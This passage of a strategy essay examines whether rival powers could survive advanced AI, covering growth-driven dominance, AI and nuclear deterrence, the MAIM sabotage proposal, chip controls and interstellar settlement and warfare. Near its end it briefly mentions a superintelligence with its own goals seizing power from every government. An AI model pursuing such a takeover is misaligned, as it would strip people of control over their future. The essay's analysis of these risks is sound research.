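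Some historical evidence supports this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that farming let people live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more accepting of inequality. In the Chinese and Prussian reforms discussed earlier, rulers gave up principles to keep up with rivals.

The main reply is what AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. If AI systems can serve any goal equally well, other powers can use whatever plan a ruthless power uses to gain influence. A power that wants to fill the world with music can build the same factories and armies as one that wants only to grow, and turn to music once it is safe. Shulman made a similar case in 2012 about civilisations that spread through space. People can't copy one another in this way, because their values affect what they can do. A pacifist makes a poor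 general, but an AI adviser to pacifists could plan a defence as well as anyone else's adviser.

The share of resources that a power's values take up therefore matters a great deal, and so does the offence–defence ratio. Suppose two equal powers face each other and one spends everything on arms. With a ratio of 3, the other needs only a third of its rival's forces to defend itself, so it can spend the remaining two-thirds of its resources on its values. With a ratio of 1, it must match its rival's forces and has nothing left for its values.

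A small disadvantage in growth can still build up over time. If one power grows by 3% a year and the other, because of its principles, by 2.9%, the first will be three times as large after about 1,100 years, enough to cancel a threefold defensive advantage. But 3% growth over that period would multiply output several hundred trillion times, which is impossible on Earth. Once growth stops, the gap stops widening. Competition would therefore have only a limited time to erode values, and a power that still had a sufficient share of resources when growth stopped could keep its values afterwards.

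Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that values decide a contest only when the coalitions are roughly equal in strength. A dominant coalition can keep its principles and still win. The danger of value erosion is therefore greatest in a balance among equals, the arrangement that was supposed to let each power stay unchanged.

Christiano listed ways in which his assumption might fail. People need food and clean air, and machines don't, so a power that protects its people is easier to threaten. It may also be easier to build AI that pursues something simple and measurable than AI that understands what a thoughtful society wants. A more basic limit is that a power can copy a rival's strategy only if its values concern ends, and some values concern means. A democracy that lets its citizens vote before it goes to war, or a state whose constitution requires a human officer to approve every strike,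 can't adopt the methods of a rival whose AI commanders act within seconds without giving up its rule. It could keep the rule only if it had a large defensive advantage or if a treaty bound its rivals to the same rule.

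## Would rival AI powers keep one another in check?

A balance among several powers lasts only if none of them outgrows the others by enough to outweigh the advantage that defenders have. Several countries and many companies are building advanced AI, but AI might speed up growth so much that a small lead grows until one power can overcome all its rivals. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly rivals can copy the leader, and on whether a country that falls behind can still threaten nuclear retaliation.

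### How a small lead could become a large one

A steady gap in growth rates takes centuries to produce dominance. If two economies start equal and one grows by 1% a year while the other stands still, the first will be about 145 times as large after 500 years. If they grow by 3% and 2%, the ratio is about 131. The slower country would have about twenty generations to notice the gap and copy the faster one, as Japan's leaders did after 1868.

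The same lag between AI powers can matter much more when AI improves faster. Capability could be measured, for example, by how much research a country's AI systems can do in a day. If that amount doubles every year, a country whose AI stays six months ahead of its rival's can do about 1.4 times as much research. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead lets the country do 64 times as much.

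Capability might double that fast if AI systems did the work of improving AI, because each generation could then build a better one more quickly. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages may already have begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering behind AI. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A 64-fold lead in research does not immediately produce a 64-fold lead in robots or missiles, and the follower has time to catch up while the leader builds them.

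### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would allow complete world domination, and most writers picture it as military. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether the leading AI country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

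If two countries both double their output every thirty years, their relative sizes stay the same. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would add to its output in turn. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Davidson's simple formula for this is:

output after *t* years = *Y* / (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

*Y* is the starting output, and *k* sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The table shows two economies of 60 and 40 units that do not trade or share technology. With *k* at 0.0005, they initially grow at 3% and 2% a year.

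| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share | Larger economy's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

The formula gives infinite output a few months later, so physical limits would have to slow growth at some point. Davidson's argument only requires output to double every couple of years. He thinks AI labour and robots could eventually double within weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate much.

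Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely tend to grow together. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (If the ratio of American to foreign output rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

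No country makes everything it needs, however. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, including ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Davidson isn't convinced that this dependence would restrain the leader. Even if a sudden break in trade cut output everywhere to a third, he argues, the leader would keep its share of world output, and once its economy was doubling every year it would recover the loss in about nineteen months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

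He takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. Customers who pay for access to a model can train their own on its answers, and rivals can take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

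The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American firms would earn the most by renting AI to run foreign factories. Robots built in Germany, for example, would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do that, or that the United States and its allies might extend their existing export controls to keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether either would be enough.

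A LessWrong comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would dwindle once AI systems did the research, because no human researcher would know the secrets and rivals could not place a human spy among the machines. The writer thinks that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But this argument covers only secrets inside the laboratory, and buyers can still learn from the products a country sells.

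Unlike a single country, a bloc that outgrew its rivals could then face the same contest among its own members. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 could combine and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. He thinks a shared ideology or AI-enforced promises could hold a bloc together, but if these failed, its members would become rivals again.

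### When leads grow and when they fade

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the competing effects of copying and self-reinforcing growth. He tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from that use improves the AI, and the profits buy more hardware. Diffusion and slow investment counteract this growth.

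Sytsma ran simulations with thousands of different assumptions and found that either the gap closes or even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, with few outcomes in between. A simplified example shows why. If the leader starts 10% ahead, and each year feedback adds 20% to the gap while diffusion removes 30%, the lead shrinks to about 1% after twenty years. If feedback instead adds 30% and diffusion removes 20%, the lead grows to 67% over the same period and keeps growing.

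Either an intelligence explosion or ordinary reinvestment could produce the second pattern. With reinvestment, the follower can delay or prevent dominance, especially if it acts while the gap is small. Once an intelligence explosion is under way, intervention generally achieves little. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it, so he describes what could happen, not how likely it is.

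Historically, technology has tended to spread to rivals. In an essay introducing the model, RAND points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded. But a rival that matches the leader's best AI models may still not match its economy, because it also needs the chips, electricity and customers to use those models on the same scale.

### Could a company become the dominant power?

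Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion of self-replicating machines and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its stock of machines doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion. If the stock doubles once a year, which Davidson first thought likely soon after AGI, the company would need between eight and nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if no one else's capital grew. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, because by then the company would have AI well beyond human level.

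A company would probably take more care than a country not to sell anything that helped its competitors. However, it depends on a government for land, electricity and legal protection, and that government would have strong security reasons to intervene. The English East India Company governed much of India with its own army, but the British government took over its territories after the rebellion of 1857. An AI company might avoid this if officials relied on its systems, or if its leaders used those systems to take over the government. In the second case, the company would rule an existing power instead of adding a new one. AI companies seem more likely to change who controls the leading states than to increase the number of rivals.

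### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A country with 99% of the world's output could not safely attack one with 1% if the smaller country could destroy its cities in return. Rendall and colleagues review several ways AI might remove this protection. It might find submarines and mobile launchers, run a missile defence that stops every missile, or help attackers break into the systems that carry launch orders.

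The attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a standard condition for when a first strike pays:

prize needed = (cost of the attack + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) / chance of success

Suppose a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker would lose 10 units in carrying out the attack and 1,000 more from retaliation. These numbers are illustrative.

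| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance of sinking all ten | Prize needed to justify the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| 90% | 35% | about 1,900 |
| 99% | 90% | about 117 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 20 |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each submarine would still fail to destroy them all about two times out of three. But raising that chance from 90% to 99% cuts the prize needed to justify an attack to about a sixteenth of what it was. The calculation also treats the submarines as independent targets. A new detection method that worked on one would probably work on all of them, so a single discovery could raise the chance of complete success from almost zero to almost 100%.

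According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Defenders can also use AI to hide launchers or protect communications, and they need only a few of their weapons to get through. Other writers think espionage would soon end any advantage. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh are more agnostic. They write that a superintelligence would have powers humans have traditionally ascribed to gods. Humans may therefore be poorly placed to predict what it could do. The best available evidence is defenders' past success at hiding submarines, but that record comes entirely from contests between human engineers.

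Leaders who wrongly believe that a rival may soon be able to disarm them might launch early in a crisis or automate the decision. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called the "dead hand", to order retaliation if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues note that several nations have recently given assurances about human control, but they think automation might still appeal to weaker countries that are losing ground. An automatic system might have acted on the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov doubted in 1983.

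If nuclear retaliation remains reliable, any of today's nine nuclear-armed states could fall far behind economically and still be safe from conquest. Countries without nuclear weapons would depend on a protector. If retaliation stops being reliable, the leader in AI could disarm the other nuclear-armed states one at a time and might soon be the only protected power left.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

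A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act before its rival's AI is finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats this incentive as the main difference from the Cold War. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits is safe as long as its threat to retaliate is credible. In the paper's model of an AGI race, a country that waits while a rival builds controllable AGI loses nearly everything and cannot strike back. The model assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, and Sytsma's two patterns differ on whether that is true.

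*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this fear into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, threats against targets unrelated to AI. States would discuss what would provoke them, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would not kill civilians.

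The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. If the threat of sabotage deterred states from starting one, no state would get a decisive advantage, and the existing powers would all survive.

Critics doubt that states could see a recursion coming. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that spies can count chips and data centres but might miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less computing power than American models. A state that misses a breakthrough might lose everything, so it has reason to treat weak evidence as an alarm. Suppose a rival has a 1 in 50 chance of attempting a recursion in a given year, and that intelligence agencies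 detect nine in ten attempts but raise a false alarm in one in ten years without an attempt. About five in six alarms would be false.

The trigger for sabotage may be hard to define. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI takes over research gradually, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), adds that waiting for full automation leaves very little time to respond. He also finds the proposal circular, because states would need inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but would get inspections only by threatening it. He would set the limit much earlier, on the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where outsiders can see more.

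Even well-timed sabotage might do too little. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In strategy exercises he joined, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. If success is worth a hundred times what the project costs, sabotage would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to make trying unprofitable.

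Carrying out threats against other targets would hurt more, but it would also be more likely to start a war. Under the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that risk against the danger of American dominance, and Wildeford and Delaney think it might prefer to risk American dominance.

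Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A state that fears a rival's superintelligence will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has proposed rules for it, so they think discussion and inspection can only help. They expect recursive self-improvement to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger, since nobody knows which cyberattack on the power grid would provoke the United States, and no one has tried to find out. Data centres are large, hot and difficult to hide, and protecting them would take money and time from research.

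The reply is strongest on the source of the danger and weaker on whether the threat would work. In the grid example, the attacker gains little, whereas a state might gain everything from superintelligence. Even if MAIM did work, it might not last. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. Sabotage becomes harder as computing becomes cheaper and research spreads to more sites. MAIM is therefore better understood as a way to preserve several powers during the transition than as a permanent balance.

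### Restraint instead of sabotage

Most of the newer proposals rely less on threats of attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. The strategy is modelled on the Cold War, when each side became safer once its forces could survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares the competition to a marathon in which a country that handles accidents and misuse well can overtake one that started faster.

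These proposals assume that a country could survive a rival's breakthrough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead examines the fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to destroy another country's independence. It calls this "trampling". Another government might act on this fear even if no such advantage were possible.

Game theorists disagree about how hard restraint would be. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), some recent work instead describes the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer restraint if it could count on the other to hold back too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back while the other races 0. Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold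 back. If the fear of losing control of AI halves the value of racing, the threshold falls to 20%.

Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned that a superintelligence with goals of its own could take power from every government. The rivalry would then end without any of the rivals winning.

### The rivalry in late 2026

Wildeford and Delaney put China's AI about six months behind that of the United States in April 2025. In December 2026 the strongest public models were still American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. It seems that two powers could both last with a gap of that size as long as capability takes many months to double. The gap would be much less reassuring if AI took over research and capability doubled faster. Public models are also an imperfect guide to the gap, since the leading companies have stronger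 models they have not released.

Open-weight models help other countries keep up, because a government without a leading laboratory can run and modify a Chinese model on its own computers. Arnold notes that they also let American analysts see how far Chinese companies have progressed. But open-weight models spread the ability to use AI more than the ability to improve it. A country that depends on a supplier's next free release is not an independent power in AI, and the supplier could stop publishing at any time.

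The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's success showed that efficient methods can make up for part of a hardware shortage. But hardware is one of the gaps in Sytsma's model, and a lasting shortage could create a wide gap between economies even if the gap between their AI models is narrow. The restrictions also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would reduce U.S. leverage. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would increase the chance of a war over the island.

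No treaty between the United States and China limits how far either may develop AI. Governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of nuclear launches, but these cover only one of the dangers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues) includes an argument that traditional arms control suits AGI badly and that an "AI cartel" separating military from civilian uses might do better. For now, the balance depends on the narrow gap in AI between the two countries and the nuclear weapons both hold.

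American politicians already speak of a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though its leaders want it to lead the world in AI by 2030. An article in Lawfare calls the idea of a race misleading because the competition has no finish line. That is true of ordinary economic competition, but if a lead in AI can become self-reinforcing, one side could become unable to catch up without either side noticing at the time.

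### Censorship by AI

A rival can also weaken a regime without attacking or outgrowing it, through the demonstration effect, when citizens compare their own country unfavorably with the rival. AI might offer a way out of Caplan's dilemma by letting a government import foreign ideas while keeping out these comparisons. AI systems could read foreign research and pass on only the engineering. If they also did much of the research at home, fewer scientists would need to study abroad.

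Since 2023 China's rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. People outside the government's control can easily undo this kind of censorship if they have the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published an altered version of DeepSeek's R1 model that answered such questions. Within China, however, the government controls which models companies may offer to the public.

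The danger Caplan described came from senior officials, so filtering what ordinary citizens see would not remove it. A ruler competing with a foreign power needs accurate reports about it, and his advisers need them too. If he censors those reports, he will misjudge his rivals, but if he leaves them uncensored, his advisers and successor can compare their own country with its rival. AI could replace most of the officials who now need such reports. That would leave fewer people to lose faith in the regime, and fewer to press for reform as the KGB did in 1985.

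## Would settling space create new rivals or fix the first division of power?

Governments on Earth can reach one another in a fraction of a second. A radio signal takes up to 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so sending an order to a settlement near that star and getting a reply would take over eight years. For a settlement on the far side of the Milky Way, the exchange would take more than 100,000 years.

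A government on Earth would need almost nine years to replace a disloyal governor at the nearest star, even with ships close to the speed of light, and far longer at most others. Its control would therefore depend almost entirely on the people or machines it had sent. Empires have coped with shorter delays. In the eighteenth century, letters between London and Calcutta took about six months each way, and the East India Company's officers fought wars that their directors opposed, but London could still recall a governor within a year or two.

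### What it costs to leave

Sending probes to other galaxies may take few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to launch self-copying machines to every galaxy still reachable despite the expansion of the universe. Robots would first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch would power the mining for the next, so the job would take about 31 years. Long electromagnetic guns would then fire the probes, which would slow down on arrival, land on an asteroid or planet, and build more machines from local material.

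The table shows how long the launches would use the swarm's whole output. The four designs differ in how the probe slows down.

| How the probe slows down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Time, 30-gram machine | Time, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
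| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket; the expansion of space slows it | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The energy needed to launch probes depends far more on their weight than on the choice of rocket. Armstrong and Sandberg considered a 30-gram probe plausible, since a one-gram acorn can already build an oak, and took a heavier figure of 500 tonnes from a cautious 1980 design. MacAskill, in his Forethought essay on path-dependence, relies on the lighter probe when he writes that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy would probably be enough to reach every star in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. Millidge (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, assumes probes of about 50 tonnes, mostly shielding, and expects so many to fail that he would send 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy. Launching a trillion of them at 90%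 of light speed would still take only about half a year of the Sun's output, not counting energy losses.

The energy needed to launch the machines looks small for anyone who controls a large part of the Sun's output, unless the machines have to be very heavy. Much smaller groups may be able to supply it too. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes roughly as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours.

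### Selection at the frontier

Robin Hanson thinks that settling space would favor the fastest colonists. In Hanson (1998), *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, colonists land at a star, build up an economy, and send out "seeds" to further stars, which belong to whoever gets there first. Suppose stars are ten light-years apart and ships travel at a tenth of light speed. Patient colonists spend 1,000 years at each star before moving on, and hasty ones spend 500. In the time the patient colonists need to spread 1,000 light-years, the hasty ones spread more than 1,800, and they reach nearly every new star first. Eventually the colonists at the frontier are the ones who travel as fast as anyone can sustain, whatever their ancestors cared about. They use a lot of their resources to send seeds, but most die on the way, and on average one seed from each star founds a new colony.

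If Hanson is right, no founder's order survives at the frontier, although the outcome is quite predictable. But his result assumes, as he states, that colonists' values vary or mutate, that each colony is free to act on its own values, that nobody can enforce ownership of empty stars, and that the process runs long enough for the fastest to pull ahead. Hanson (2008) wrote that what our descendants do at the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

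The number of generations is probably the weakest point. With hops of ten light-years, crossing the Milky Way takes about 10,000 successive colonies. If each new colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing its values, the original values have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their targets, so two or three generations would be enough to settle every star within reach, and the original values would have at least a 99.7% chance of surviving. *Space races* draws the same contrast between Hanson's many short hops and long-range settlement, which gives selection little time to act.

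In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney argues that colonies on other worlds in the solar system would become independent powers with little in common and access to terrible weapons, making catastrophe more likely. The philosopher Émile Torres expects colonies to grow so different that none could trust the others. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. Neither side has evidence from an actual case. The closest analogies, such as European colonies in the Americas, did break away, but people settled them and raised children with loyalties of their own.

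### Colonies that carry the same values

Carl Shulman thinks that a civilisation could carry its founder's values across space with almost no loss of speed. In a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), he imagined two civilisations that start spreading at the same time. One, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill the stars with happy lives, and the other, the Locusts, wants only to expand. The Eudaimonians can behave just like the Locusts until they reach the last accessible galaxy, and start making people happy then. Until that point, their probes need only carry some extra instructions. A probe already has to carry an AI, star maps and a great deal of engineering, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

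This works only because the reachable universe is finite. If the supply of empty stars were endless, even a tiny handicap would eventually let faster rivals surround the Eudaimonians.

Hanson answered in the comments that the trick requires controlling a large share of the frontier at the start, and a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. Another commenter raised the problem of defence, which seems harder to me. If settlers have to use all their resources for arms to keep a star, they will have none left for happiness.

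Copying errors are a smaller worry, since Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the data a probe needs would weigh only a few grams, and error correction can keep it intact. Keeping interpretations consistent is harder. In Forethought's study, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer an institution with one central authority that rules on what its goals mean in unclear cases, because scattered authorities could diverge and come into conflict. A colony around another star can't wait decades or millennia for a ruling, so it would need its own copy of the authority, and two copies that had learned different things might answer the same question differently.

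Home could not govern most colonies, even with very long delays. Millidge estimates that it could receive replies only from galaxies within half the reachable distance, or about an eighth of the reachable volume. Colonists sent farther would permanently lose contact with home. Their institutions and values could still persist, but no common government would connect the colonies.

### Keeping the first share-out

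MacAskill thinks it plausible that star systems are much easier to hold than to take. If so, the first distribution of them would last, whether or not the colonies agreed about anything. He considers several ways of making that distribution. Under "finders keepers", the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A negotiated allocation might be fairer, but if its principles were mistaken, the mistake would also last.

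The first division of space would fix who owns what without fixing how the owners live. A power that held a thousand star systems securely could still have a revolution in every one of them. But it would have no rival able to exploit the revolution, as outsiders did when they overthrew several Chinese dynasties.

### Can anyone defend a star?

Any power that can settle other stars can also wreck a planet there, because its probes could be used as weapons. One kilogram moving at 90% of light speed carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. If one of Millidge's 50-tonne probes did not slow down, it would hit with about 1.4 million megatons. That is hundreds of times the combined yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

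*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) makes the most detailed case that war in space favours the defender. Millidge is an AI researcher and warns that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin presented the argument in a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Millidge imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each under one civilisation with mature technology and the energy of a whole galaxy. The attacker has three weapons: lasers, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

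A laser gives no warning, but its beam can't change direction. Anyone firing from Andromeda sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. It can hit a star or planet, which moves predictably, but not a habitat that keeps changing its orbit. A projectile can steer towards its target, but it is slower than light, so the defender may see it coming. A fleet has to brake, and in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge compares the braking exhaust to a beacon that would burn for thousands of years. Braking also takes a lot of fuel. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket needs a launch mass of 13.6 tonnes to stop a 30-gram machine travelling at 80% of light speed.

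Millidge concludes that an attacker would spend more than it could hope to gain. He allows exceptions when the attacker hates the defender for its own sake or when the defender is young and unprepared.

Millidge discusses war between galaxies, however, while MacAskill's argument is about star systems, and distance is the defender's main advantage. The defender's warning time is the gap between when light from the launch arrives and when the projectile does.

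| Distance | Warning, projectile at 90% of light speed | Warning, projectile at 99% | Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune to the Sun (4.2 light-hours) | 28 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 5.7 months | 16 days | 8.5 years |
| 1,000 light-years | 111 years | 10 years | 2,000 years |
| Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 278,000 years | 25,000 years | 5 million years |

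Lasers are also more effective at short range. An unsigned critic of Millidge, in *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out that he underestimates how far a beam spreads. By the standard formula, infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would be about 58 million kilometres across by the time it reached Andromeda, far too faint to do harm. At the nearest star, the same beam would be only about 100 kilometres across. A power that put the whole output of a star like the Sun into it could boil the Earth's oceans in about ten seconds, without any warning.

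Attackers at a neighbouring star could therefore destroy a planet, but they would have much more trouble hitting people who had left their planets. If a habitat randomly changed its speed by one metre per second, it would be roughly 270,000 kilometres from its expected position after 8.5 years, and the beam would miss it. Millidge recommends replacing planets and fixed collectors with billions of such moving habitats. This wastes some energy, and the critic notes that spreading people out does not hide them, since they give off the same heat, but the beam would still miss a visible habitat that had moved.

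The contest between attack and defence is closer for projectiles. The critic calculates that pushing a million-tonne projectile off course at 25 metres a second would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than the light nudge Millidge describes. Over 4,000 seconds, that push would make it miss its target by 100 kilometres. Launching the projectile at 90% of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it still takes a million times less energy. But the defender has little time to act. The projectile covers the last light-hour in 4,000 seconds, and the light that reveals it takes 3,600 seconds to reach lasers beside the target, which leaves only 400 seconds to deflect it. To be safe, a defender would need sensors and lasers far out in every direction, and they would have to work against every projectile.

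The critic's broadest objection is that Millidge derives a stalemate by assuming two equal powers, when powers are usually unequal. Inequality matters most in the first centuries of settlement. A new colony with one asteroid mine has none of the defences that make a mature system hard to take, while its older neighbours may already be able to use a star's energy. So even if MacAskill is right about mature systems, the lasting division of power may be the one left by the early wars rather than the one at launch.

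Destroying a star system is also easier than capturing it, but an attacker gains much less from a burnt planet than from a conquered one. A power might still strike first if it feared that a neighbour was about to do so. Between stars whose people live on planets, I would therefore expect something closer to nuclear deterrence than to security through strong defences. Deterrence should be sturdier there in one respect, because a power with settlements at thirty stars could retaliate from any of them.

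### Orbit, the Moon and the way out

The solar system is small enough for one government, since orders reach the Moon in 1.3 seconds and Mars in minutes, faster than any message could cross a kingdom before the telegraph. Attackers also have their greatest advantage there, because warnings are short and nearly everyone lives on one planet with a predictable orbit. Millidge (2017), in *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy*, thinks an independent settlement could easily steer an asteroid at Earth, and that expansion into space is practically the worst thing an Earth nation could do for its own security. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that any technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. But Millidge's "easily" is too strong, because an asteroid takes months or years to arrive, and a government that was watching could push it off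 course.

Nobody controls even the nearest part of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming the Moon or putting nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons there and provides for no inspectors in orbit. The United States and China both plan to land people near the Moon's south pole, where there is ice and a few ridges get almost constant sunlight, and the treaty gives little guidance on who may use a site that has room for only one base. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a panellist said that nearly every space power has some means of electronic warfare, though far fewer have the more escalatory weapons. Council on Geostrategy's *Embracing orbital warfare* says that states are already spying on and threatening one another's satellites, short of open conflict.

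Analysts disagree about who has the advantage in orbit. Satellites follow predictable paths, which favours the attacker. But Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites have shifted the balance towards defence, since destroying a few achieves nothing. Millidge makes the same argument for dispersed habitats. Townsend (2020) adds that the balance differs with the level of warfare, and that it is hard to tell a defensive satellite from an offensive one. For example, a craft that can approach and repair a satellite could also disable it.

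A world monopoly would have to stop anyone from leaving to build up a rival around another star, so orbit would matter to it mainly as the way out.

Catching fugitives afterwards would be hard. If a probe leaves at 90% of light speed and a pursuer follows ten years later at 99%, the pursuer catches up 110 years after the probe left, about 99 light-years out. By then the fugitives could have stopped at any of more than ten thousand stars. If the probe travels at 99% and the pursuer at 99.9%, the pursuer catches up more than 1,100 years after the probe left. Hanson argued more generally in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that where colonists already travel as fast as they can sustain, the resources needed to catch those who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

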